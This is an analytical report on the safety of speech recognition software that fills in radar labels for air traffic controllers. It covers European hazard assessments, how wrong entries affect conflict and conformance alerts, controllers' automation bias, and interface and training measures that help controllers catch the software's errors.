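Some conflict alerts project each aircraft's radar track forward without using the label. Others predict that an aircraft will level off at its cleared altitude, which avoids unnecessary alerts about aircraft that will level off in time. A conformance monitor compares the aircraft's path with its clearance, so it always depends on the recorded clearance. The table shows how a wrong label affects tools that rely on it.

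| Controller said | Label shows | Situation | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5,000 | The pilot correctly descends to 4,000 | False conformance alert below 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | The pilot wrongly continues to 4,000 | No conformance alert |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | Another aircraft is level at 4,000 | False conflict alert |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | Another aircraft is level at 4,000 | No conflict alert, or a late one |

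The last row is the most worrying because it can follow directly from the controller's misuse of the label. The false 5,000 first leads the controller to send the Austrian flight to 4,000, then stops the conflict alert from warning about it. The controller and the conflict alert are not independent safeguards, because both use the same wrong number. A conflict alert based only on radar tracks would still work, as would the collision avoidance systems on board the aircraft.

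Missing alerts should be much rarer than false ones, because a conformance alert goes missing only if a pilot's mistake happens to match the software's, while a correct descent past a wrong altitude is enough to set off a false alert. In the Vienna runs with speech recognition, 19 altitudes were missing and 16 were added, though some of these were the same error counted twice. If each affected altitude had set off one alert, the controller would have had a false alert every 24 to 44 minutes, compared with every 10 to 14 minutes with manual entry. Controllers who get false alerts this often could come to treat an alert as a sign of a bad label and respond late to a real deviation.

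### A clearance on the wrong aircraft's label

If the software picks the wrong callsign, the 4,000 appears on the label of the Austrian flight, which is level at 8,000 feet, while Air Serbia's label still shows 6,000. Air Serbia triggers a conformance alert soon after it leaves 6,000, and the controller may then discover the mistake.

The error in the Austrian label may take longer to notice. The aircraft stays at 8,000 feet, so a tool has to detect that it hasn't started to descend, after allowing the crew some time to begin. If the flight was already descending to 5,000 feet, the false 4,000 produces no mismatch until the aircraft levels off. In the meantime, the controller may keep other traffic away from 4,000 feet when it is actually free, which is inefficient but safe. The greater danger is that the controller thinks 5,000 feet will be free and sends another aircraft there.

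### The European hazard assessment

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues followed SESAR's safety method, which covers how much a new system reduces existing risks when it works and how much risk it adds when it fails. Their paper concentrates on failures. They drew the sequence of steps for each use of the software, went through it with operational experts to find hazards, and then used fault trees to trace the causes.

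A workshop with three controllers, concept designers and safety experts rated the severity of each hazard. The rating determines how often the hazard may occur:

| Severity class | Effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | Serious incident | 1 in a million |
| 3 | Major incident | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | No limit |

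The workshop put all eight hazards in class 5. The effects below come from the full hazard table, reprinted in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*.

| Hazard | Effect listed in the assessment |
|---|---|
| The output is late | The controller may concentrate on one flight until the entry appears |
| The software misses a callsign spoken by a pilot | The controller has to search for the aircraft |
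| The software misses a callsign spoken by the controller | Negligible, because the controller is already attending to the aircraft |
| The software highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls | The controller may give the clearance to the wrong aircraft |
| The software highlights the wrong aircraft when the controller calls | Minor, because the controller is already attending to the right one |
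| The software misses a command | The controller has to enter it by hand |
| The software gets a command wrong | The controller has to recognise the error and change the entry |
| The software puts a command on the wrong aircraft | The controller corrects it; otherwise monitoring aids detect it |

The difference between classes 4 and 5 matters because neither the software nor manual entry would have met the limit for class 4. With the software, the Vienna controllers left 72 added entries in 14 hours. Even if 20 aircraft had been on the frequency the whole time, this would be about one for every four flight hours, more than 250 times the limit. With manual entry, they left 108 in the same time. Current practice therefore suggests that class 4 would be too strict for most wrong labels, but it doesn't show that every wrong label is harmless.

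One of the ratings is hard to understand. If the software highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls, the controller may speak to that aircraft, which could then change course or altitude. The assessment compares this with entering a clearance in the wrong label by hand, which doesn't move an aircraft. The readback may reveal the confusion, but the potential effect of speaking to the wrong pilot is clearly worse. This hazard comes from highlighting callsigns in pilots' speech, which the Vienna software did not do.

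### Where the 85% and 2.5% limits come from

Because no hazard was above class 5, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues did not need a numerical safety target, and they based the performance requirements on what controllers need to do their work. The software should recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands and get less than 2.5% wrong. For pilots' speech, it should recognise more than 75% and get less than 5% wrong.

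The Vienna software got 2.8% of all commands wrong, which is over the limit for errors. It met the limit, with 2.4% wrong, only when commands that don't appear in the label were left out. Leaving them out is reasonable for label filling, because an error in a command that the label doesn't display can't make the label wrong.

The limits don't specify how many errors controllers must catch or how many may remain. A system that just met them would get wrong or miss up to 15 of every 100 commands. If controllers fixed half of these errors, roughly the share they fixed in Vienna, up to 7.5% of entries would remain wrong or missing. By the revised Vienna count, controllers working by hand left 7.0% wrong or missing. A system could therefore meet both limits without making the labels any more accurate than manual entry does.

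SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023), the project's validation report, records that an exercise in Vienna and one on airspace displays met the safety criterion for accuracy and error rates, but the Madrid exercise and one in Rome did not. The project counted this as a partial pass, which required only one successful exercise.

Another criterion required recognition rates to differ by no more than 2.5 percentage points between types of command. The summary table lists this as passed for Vienna, but the detailed results say it was not met. The detailed results are more plausible, since the software recognised altitudes far better than descent rates. The report also notes that the Vienna runs included very few abnormal situations, so they provide little evidence about wrong labels during an emergency, when a controller has less time to check and a colleague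 may have to step in.

### When the controller doesn't notice

The hazard table assumes that the controller will notice a wrong command. It lists extra work and a disrupted workflow as the effects, and correcting the entry by hand as the remedy. It doesn't cover the case in which the controller leaves the false 5,000 uncorrected and the software accepts it after ten seconds. The table treats a missed command similarly, since it relies on the controller to enter the command by hand.

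The assessment considers an unnoticed error when the command is entered for the wrong aircraft. According to the assessment, the pilot still follows the spoken clearance, and clearance monitoring aids will "soon" detect the wrong entry. That is plausible for an aircraft that clearly deviates from what its label shows, but it assumes that the control room has such a tool and that controllers respond to its alerts. It also leaves out what the controller or a colleague might do before the error is detected.

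Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues looked for failures that could affect several parts of the system at once. They analysed command prediction, word recognition and command extraction, but didn't follow an accepted error into the tools that use the label. They partly acknowledge this gap, writing that combining speech recognition with conformance monitoring or conflict detection may require a detailed assessment of how the components interact.

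The human performance report does include the missing case, in which a controller "does not realize the wrong command" before the system accepts it, and warns of overreliance and reduced situation awareness. To study this, the project planned simulations with questionnaires on trust and situation awareness, but questionnaires can't measure how many errors controllers never noticed.

Under one criterion in the same report, controllers were supposed to detect and correct more than 50% of the wrong and missed commands, which would have tested the problem directly. The summary tables of the validation report, published a month later, don't include this criterion. Vienna would have been a borderline case, because Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues put the corrected share at 50%, and the click log is compatible with a lower figure. Controllers could also have met the criterion while missing almost half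 of the errors.

Controllers in the project worried that nobody was checking for their errors or the system's. The human performance report therefore recommends continuous monitoring of the software's output to find errors that people have missed. The recommendation was still open when the report appeared in March 2023.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues answer the concern about unnoticed errors mainly by arguing that existing monitoring aids will stop errors from escalating, and that controllers also leave errors when they enter everything by hand. The second argument is stronger. In Vienna, 1.8% of altitudes were wrong or missing with the speech recognition software and 4.2% without it, so the software would have given better data to a conflict alert that relies on cleared altitudes.

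The comparison with manual entry leaves some doubt because software errors could have different consequences from human ones, for example if they enter more clearances for the wrong aircraft. People may also trust a label more if they believe a machine records every clearance. The trial didn't show whether controllers check less after months of use. The first reply is convincing only for monitoring aids that don't depend on the wrong entry, or that reveal it before anyone acts on it.

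The assessment also doesn't cover software that sends its output to the cockpit. In the Rome exercise, speech recognition filled in data-link messages, which the controller then had to approve. According to the human performance report, an aircraft could receive incorrect information if the software recognises only part of an altitude or heading, and this could affect safety.

### The Frankfurt failure analysis

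*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by the developers of the Frankfurt apron system, analyses how the software could fail and what each failure would do. It identifies four indirect dangers: too many disruptive errors, results that controllers can't easily see, no way to override the software, and "overconfidence/complacency".

Better recognition reduces the first danger, a clear display the second and a correction function the third, but none of these guarantees that an overconfident controller will check for errors. To assess the fourth danger, the developers therefore asked what could happen if nobody corrected the errors. This is a better starting point than assuming that the controller will intervene, because it shows which errors the rest of the system must tolerate.

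Controllers in the trial thought that the few errors could not have put them in critical situations. One pointed out that simulated aircraft sometimes followed the software's mistakes, which a real pilot would not do, so the simulation may have made some errors look more dangerous than they would be at work. But the controllers could judge only the errors they knew about, and the trial covered an apron, where aircraft move slowly and pilots can usually see each other.

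An uncorrected entry could have more serious effects if other airport tools rely on it. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) describes alerts that detect conflicts between the clearances controllers have entered. Suppose a controller clears one aircraft to take off and another to cross the same runway. If the speech recognition software misses the crossing clearance and nobody corrects the error, the alert system has only the take-off clearance and can't warn of the conflict. A separate alert based on surveillance could still go off when the second aircraft enters the runway, but that leaves much less time to react. If taxiway lights guide pilots along the recorded route, an incorrect entry could also show a pilot the wrong route.

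### Checks that don't rely on the controller

Software can compare an accepted entry with evidence from the aircraft. Modern airliners use a radar data link called Mode S to transmit the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot. When the Air Serbia crew selects 4,000 feet, the software can detect that this doesn't match the 5,000 on the label. Radar can show the same error later. A second recogniser could also transcribe the pilot's readback and compare it with the entry.

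| Check | Label shows 5,000 instead of 4,000 | Label still shows 6,000 | 4,000 is on another aircraft's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected altitude | Mismatch once the crew selects 4,000 | Mismatch once the crew selects 4,000 | Both aircraft can show a mismatch |
| Radar track | Mismatch below 5,000 | Mismatch soon after the descent starts | Depends on both aircraft's movements |
| Pilot's readback | Different altitude | Readback without a matching entry | Different callsign |

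The most promising check for altitudes is to compare the label with the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits by Mode S. This check doesn't depend on recognising anyone's speech, and it can reveal an error before the aircraft reaches the wrong level. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues recommend comparing Mode S data with the label, but give no detection or false-alarm rate. The check would produce some false alarms, for example when a crew is slow to select the new altitude or has a good reason to select a different one. Headings can't be checked in the same way, because European aircraft usually transmit their current heading, not the selected one.

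If the label shows 5,000 and the crew has selected 4,000, either the label is wrong or the crew misheard the clearance, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The system shouldn't copy the crew's value into the label, because that would remove the evidence if the crew made the mistake. The controller would have to ask the pilot or check the recorded call.

Readback comparison also covers headings and speeds. It has to compare meanings, because pilots often use different words from the controller. For example, "nineteen eight" and "one one nine decimal eight" are the same radio frequency. The European research project HAAWAII aimed to detect more than half of pilots' readback errors with a false-alarm rate below 10%. These targets did not cover wrong labels.

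The usefulness of such a system depends on whether the 10% is a share of correct readbacks or of alarms. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 readbacks are wrong and the software detects five of them. If it also flagged 10% of the correct readbacks, it would raise 99 false alarms. If 10% of its alarms were false, it would raise less than one false alarm on average.

A rough calculation shows how many label errors readback comparison could catch. For every 100 commands in Vienna, the software got about 2.4 wrong and missed 5.1. Suppose that pilots read back every command correctly, and that a second recogniser just meets the limits for pilots' speech, getting 75% of commands right and 5% wrong. If the two recognisers made errors independently, the comparison would catch about 1.8 of the wrong entries and 3.8 of the missing ones. It would also raise about 4.6 false alarms about correct entries.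 Slightly more than half of the alarms would therefore be about real errors, assuming the controller had not yet corrected any.

That would help if controllers could check an alarm quickly, but it would mean about ten alarms per 100 commands, or almost one a minute at the Vienna rate. The system could wait until the controller has had a chance to correct the entry, or raise an alarm only when the selected altitude also disagrees with the label. Either rule would reduce alarms, but the second would miss some errors.

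### What European rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between AI that assists a person (level 1) and AI that works with a person as a team (level 2). The level affects how much safety analysis a developer must do. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition in level 2A, where the person and the system cooperate. They did not explicitly assess whether the AI was trustworthy. They write that the safety assessment must continue while the system is in service, using operational data and reported occurrences.

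Occurrence reports miss most unnoticed label errors, so a provider would also have to compare a sample of accepted entries with recordings of what controllers said, as the developers did after the Vienna trial. The comparison would show whether controllers correct a smaller share of errors after months of use.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, addresses automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. Awareness may not be enough, because students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after an explanation of automation bias.

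Article 14 does not apply directly to most air traffic control software. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic and some utilities, but not air traffic. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, including rules on air traffic management systems. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. A label-filling provider's duties therefore depend mainly on aviation rules and on the safety assessment its authority accepts.

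The hazard rating could also affect whether those future rules cover label filling. Article 108 concerns AI systems that are safety components, which the Act defines as components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A provider could cite the class 5 ratings to argue that label filling meets neither condition. That argument would be much weaker in a control room where conflict alerts or conformance monitoring use the entries.

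## Interface and training measures that help controllers notice errors

In Vienna, controllers fixed only about half of the software's errors. Designers could try to raise that share by changing what the screen shows or what the controller has to do, and trainers could teach controllers which errors to expect. Controllers have tried several such measures in simulators, but the developers mostly measured workload and opinions rather than how many errors the controllers noticed. No controller trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested any of these measures.

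| Measure | Who has tried it | Effect on noticing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marking doubtful values | University volunteers correcting text | No overall gain |
| Highlighting the callsign | Controllers | Not measured |
| Requiring a click only for risky commands | No published trial | Unknown |
| Correcting by touch instead of mouse | Controllers | Slightly fewer label errors |
| Tracking the controller's gaze instead of requiring clicks | One licensed controller and one former trainee | Not measured |
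| Alert for a clearance with no entry | No published trial | Unknown |
| Training with deliberate failures | Engineering students | Fewer missed faults, but no fewer wrong diagnoses accepted |
| Planting errors in live labels | No published trial | Unknown |

### Marking doubtful values

The software already calculates how plausible each command is, so it could, for example, put a dashed line under a doubtful altitude to show the controller where to look first.

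Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, tested confidence marking on dictated text. Sixteen volunteers each dictated 40 short paragraphs and then clicked on the errors in the transcript, without seeing the original. For half the paragraphs, the software underlined low-confidence words in red. Like controllers, the volunteers checked words they had just spoken.

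| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Low-confidence errors, which the software could underline | 81% | 92% |
| High-confidence errors, which it left unmarked | 82% | 71% |

The improvement for underlined errors is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.1%). The decline for unmarked errors is less certain (p = 8.5%), but it is what one would expect if people stop checking unmarked words. Volunteers also did not check faster with the underlining.

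The gain and the loss are both about 11 percentage points, so they cancel out if the software marks half of the errors. If it marks a share u, the share of errors that people find changes by

11 × u − 11 × (1 − u) = 22 × u − 11 percentage points

The overall results imply that u was about 60% in this experiment, which fits the small gain of three points.

Newer recognisers are not clearly better at identifying their own errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine of them in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. The confidence scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and only about half of the flagged words were wrong. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each recording afterwards.

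In one experiment, 36 people corrected transcripts while the recording played, with no chance to replay it. They removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% when the software highlighted possible errors. When it highlighted many more words to catch more errors, they removed 45%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Marking would add little work for a controller. For every 1,000 label commands, the Vienna software displayed about 24 wrong values. If it marked half of them and an equal number of correct ones, the controller would see 24 marks. The danger is that the controller might trust the 12 unmarked wrong values more than before. Marking also can't help with a missed command, because there is no value to mark.

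Designers could make the marks more useful by making them easier to find. Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, proposed a command that moves the cursor to the next suspect word. A controller could use a similar key to jump to the next doubtful label. But designers should first measure what share of wrong commands the software can identify at the site, and leave the marks out if that share is around half or lower.

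### Highlighting the callsign during the call

A controller normally says the callsign first, so the software can highlight the aircraft before the call ends. For example, a frame could appear around an Air Serbia flight while the controller is still saying "descend four thousand feet". If the frame appears around an Austrian flight instead, the controller learns of the problem before a false altitude appears on that flight's label.

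*Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Shetty, Helmke and colleagues) proposed highlighting callsigns early, mainly to save controllers from searching for an aircraft when its pilot calls. Controllers have worked with highlighted callsigns in several simulators, including the one in Madrid. Those trials measured how often the software found the right aircraft and what the controllers thought of it, but not whether the highlight helped them notice when the software had picked the wrong aircraft.

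A missing highlight can also be a useful warning, but only if the software rarely misses a callsign. According to Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, the Madrid developers expected their software to recognise only 50% to 85% of callsigns, while the Vienna developers aimed for over 97%. At the Madrid rates, at least one call in seven would have no highlight, and controllers would soon stop wondering why. A missing highlight would be unusual enough to be worth checking if the Vienna software met its target.

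A highlight shown early could jump from one aircraft to another if their callsigns differ only in the last letter, because the speech-to-text engine revises its words until the call ends. Waiting for the complete callsign would avoid most of these jumps and still leave time before the end of the sentence.

The highlight can also fail because the controller is looking at the right aircraft and doesn't see another one light up across the screen. It also doesn't help with a wrong value on the right aircraft, which is the more common error. Wrong callsigns are still worth targeting because they take the most work to repair.

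### Requiring a click only for risky commands

A system could require a click for altitudes, where a wrong entry can make conflict alerts unreliable, and let other values time out. Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea (2021), in *Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*, suggest a related idea, still only a proposal, of setting the time limits by type of command. They argue that confirming altitudes and headings may matter more in dense traffic than confirming frequency changes.

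The Vienna figures give an idea of the extra work. Controllers there gave about 456 label commands an hour, averaged over medium and heavy traffic. If commands increase in proportion to arrivals, this makes about 530 an hour in heavy traffic. Roughly 31% of the commands were altitudes and 15% were headings. The last column assumes that each click takes 1.5 seconds, including the mouse movement.

| Commands that need a click | Clicks per hour | Average interval | Time spent per hour |
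|---|---|---|---|
| Altitudes | 165 | 22 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Altitudes and headings | 245 | 15 seconds | 6 minutes |
| All label commands | 530 | 7 seconds | 13 minutes |

These are upper estimates, because one click can cover several values from the same call and a missed command leaves nothing to click on. Controllers in other airspace may also need fewer clicks. In a Düsseldorf simulation with 38 arrivals an hour, Ohneiser and colleagues counted about 180 commands in 45 minutes, 36% of them altitudes, which would mean about 87 altitude clicks an hour.

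Manual entry in Vienna averaged about 15 minutes an hour, so requiring a click for everything would use up most of the time the software saves. Requiring clicks only for altitudes is more reasonable, but the benefit could still be small. In the Vienna runs with speech recognition, 16 added altitudes remained after 14 hours, or about 1.3 an hour when scaled to heavy traffic. If the clicks halved that rate, controllers would make about 250 clicks for each wrong altitude prevented. That may be worthwhile where a conflict alert uses the altitude, but probably not where no other system does.

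The calculation also assumes that controllers read the value before they click. When confirming is right almost every time, people can learn to click as soon as the prompt appears. The log then records a confirmation even though the controller did not check the value.

The layout of the label can make errors easier to miss. As Ohneiser and colleagues point out, the check mark is in a corner of the label, so clicking it draws the controller's eyes away from the number. Asking the controller to click on the altitude would at least keep their eyes on it.

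Experiments on other systems show that requiring people to act doesn't guarantee that they check carefully. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid reported faults, diagnosed them and suggested repairs, but the students had to order each repair themselves. The aid's diagnosis of the final fault was wrong, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. In Skitka's second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction also didn't reduce errors.

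Neither experiment proves that the response had become a reflex. Bahner's students checked the later diagnoses about as thoroughly as the earlier ones, looking up 60% of the relevant information on average. They also dealt with only 14 faults in 100 minutes, far fewer than the 165 altitudes a controller might have to confirm in an hour. A trial with controllers could test for reflexive clicking by measuring how soon they click after a value appears and whether they confirm wrong values as quickly as correct ones.

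### Making corrections easier

Controllers sometimes see an error but leave it because they decide that fixing it is too much trouble. DLR tried to reduce this effort by letting controllers correct and confirm entries with taps and swipes on a touch device instead of a mouse. Ohneiser reports that with touch, labels were in a wrong state 7.5% less often and stayed that way for ten seconds less. Controllers also finished a side task 15% faster.

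This is the only measure discussed here with a published effect on label errors in a controller trial, and the effect is modest. Controllers rated their workload slightly higher with touch (78.5) than with the mouse (74.2), but both ratings were lower than for manual entry without speech recognition (87.0). With a touch layer over the radar display, the controller's hand would also cover the traffic and the arm would get tired. Making errors easier to correct also doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed.

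### Directing the controller's gaze

An eye tracker below the screen can estimate which label the controller is looking at. The software can then draw attention to new entries that the controller has not looked at, and treat a look as confirmation instead of asking for a click.

Ohneiser and colleagues built such a system and tested it in May 2021. A recognised value appeared in yellow. If the controller did not look at the label, a frame around it changed colour every five seconds, and after 25 seconds the software discarded the value. If the controller did look, the frame turned green and the controller had ten seconds to correct the value before the software accepted it. Resting the mouse pointer on the label counted as looking.

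The two participants looked at every label with new entries, about 123 times per run, and the stronger colours rarely appeared. This shows that the tracking worked, but also that the test was easy to pass. The tracker is accurate to about a centimetre, so it can't distinguish reading the altitude from reading the speed. If a controller glances at the Air Serbia label to plan the aircraft's next turn, the software treats the altitude as checked. If controllers look at nearly every label anyway, this system will accept almost as many wrong values as a simple timeout.

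The trial could not show whether gaze tracking helps people catch errors, because a plausibility check had removed almost all wrong commands before they reached the display. Average workload ratings were higher with gaze tracking than with clicks, at 7 compared with 4 on one scale and 51 compared with 35 on another. The participants found it physically demanding to hold their gaze on a label, and sometimes saw too many green frames at once. Clicking had also made them feel they had finished the check, while with gaze tracking they had to wait for the value to turn white. These results are tentative, because the trial had only two participants and the display lagged by a second, but they don't yet support replacing clicks with gaze tracking.

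Gaze tracking could be more useful for catching values entered for the wrong aircraft, because controllers are least likely to look at those. Discarding values the controller hasn't looked at would remove some of these errors, but it would also remove correct entries that a busy controller didn't look at in time. It might be better to keep an unseen value on the label and mark it as unchecked.

A larger trial used gaze tracking for other events. In *Please have a Look here*, Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues (2019) gave five Hungarian controllers a display that highlighted handovers and conflicts they had not looked at. The display first put a frame around the label, then added a pale circle around the aircraft and finally made the circle glow. The controllers' average acceptance rating rose from 2.8 to 7.4 out of 10, and they found it easier to prioritise alerts. One measure of situation awareness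 rose, but another fell slightly. Average workload fell on one scale and stayed the same on another.

The software detects when a controller has completed a handover, and it repeats those cues if the controller has looked but not acted. It can't do the same for a false 5,000 on the Air Serbia label, because it can't detect that the value is wrong. If the controller looks at the label and doesn't correct it, the entry may be right or the controller may have misread it.

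Attention cues may help more during quiet periods. Ohneiser describes a trial in which 14 Italian controllers mainly monitored automated traffic. The system tracked their gaze and brain activity, highlighted aircraft they had neglected, and gave them more tasks when their alertness fell. After 40 minutes, alertness as measured from brain activity had fallen by 21% with this support and by almost 50% without it. The trial does not show how much of the difference came from the gaze cues. Wearing head sensors for a whole shift would also be a considerable burden.

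Directing attention away from some aircraft could make label errors harder to find. SESAR JU describes a system that fades the labels of aircraft unlikely to come into conflict, so that controllers can concentrate on the others. If the algorithm relies on a wrong altitude, it could fade the label that needs correcting. A designer who combines this system with speech recognition should keep a label at full brightness until someone has checked its new values.

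### Alerting the controller to a clearance with no entry

The measures above help little when the software misses a command, which happened about twice as often in Vienna as a wrong value. The software still detects that the controller has transmitted, and it usually recognises the callsign. If it recognises "air serbia seven echo lima" but extracts no command, it could show an empty purple cell on that label. This would restore the prompt that the controller loses when no value appears.

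The label-filling trials did not test such an alert. The closest precedent is Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation software, which underlined an empty space where it had probably dropped a word. They did not report separately whether this helped people find missing words.

At the Vienna rates, the software would miss about 27 label commands an hour in heavy traffic, and controllers would not enter about 12 of them. The alert could catch some of these, but it would also appear after calls that contain nothing to record, such as a greeting or a request to repeat a message. Controllers would learn to ignore the empty cell if there were too many of these false alarms. The software could reduce them by showing the cell only when it has recognised a word such as "descend" or "heading" but no usable value.

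The alert would still not catch every missing entry. If the controller gives a heading and an altitude in one call and the software extracts only the heading, a simple rule would not flag the missing altitude. It would also miss calls in which the software failed to recognise the callsign, because the software could not place the cell without it. Comparing entries with the pilot's readback could catch some of these cases.

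### Training on a system that fails

Telling people that automation can fail has little effect on how they check it, so trainers can let them experience failures instead. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, half the students also experienced two faults that the aid did not announce, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that announced every fault.

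In the main session, the aid failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth of the 14 faults.

| Failure of the aid | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm: did not respond in time | 80% | 18% |
| Second fault without an alarm: did not respond in time | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: ordered the wrong repair | About 74% | About 74% |

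Students who had already experienced missed faults did much better than the others the first time the aid failed to raise an alarm. The others had caught up by the second time, presumably because the first failure had taught them the same lesson. But experiencing missed faults did not make students more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Training for label filling should therefore include both missing and wrong values, and probably also values on the wrong aircraft, since controllers have to look elsewhere to find those.

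*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because failure training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. Training can make people check information more often, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to reject it.

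Nobody has published a test of failure training with controllers who use speech recognition. The students were new to the system and did the main session directly after their training, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. The Vienna controllers also saw wrong values every few minutes and still seem to have missed about half of them. Exposure to errors is therefore not enough by itself, and controllers at work lack someone to tell them about the errors they missed.

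A trainer could help controllers notice errors by putting wrong and missing values into a simulator run and replaying the ones they overlooked. This takes simulator and instructor time. It could backfire if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, because controllers would learn to look for errors like 24,000 feet in place of 5,000. The trainer should therefore use errors that the local software has made.

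### Planting errors in live work

Airport security software sometimes inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. An air navigation service provider could likewise occasionally change a correct label entry and record whether the controller notices. Controllers would then have a reason to keep checking even if the software almost never made a mistake, and the provider would learn how well they check at work.

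The objections to planting errors are much stronger for a radar label than for a bag. A screener can stop the belt, and the software can reveal the fictional weapon before the bag moves on. Aircraft keep flying, so a planted 5,000 on the Air Serbia label could mislead the controller or a colleague until somebody removes it, even if the value is kept out of conflict alerts.

Planted errors could also damage trust in the record. A controller who sees a strange altitude might assume it is a test and leave it for the software to remove. After an incident, investigators would have to work out which false values the provider had planted. Controllers could reasonably object if the provider misleads them while holding them responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

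Providers don't need to plant errors if the software already makes enough of its own. With speech recognition, the Vienna controllers left about 16 errors per hour in the labels. By comparing one hour of accepted entries with the recorded calls, a provider could show a controller many of the errors they had missed, without adding any false values to the screen. The comparison takes staff time because someone has to transcribe the calls accurately. If the software improves until an hour's sample contains hardly any errors, planted ones would be more useful, but it would still be safer to plant them in a simulator than during live operations.
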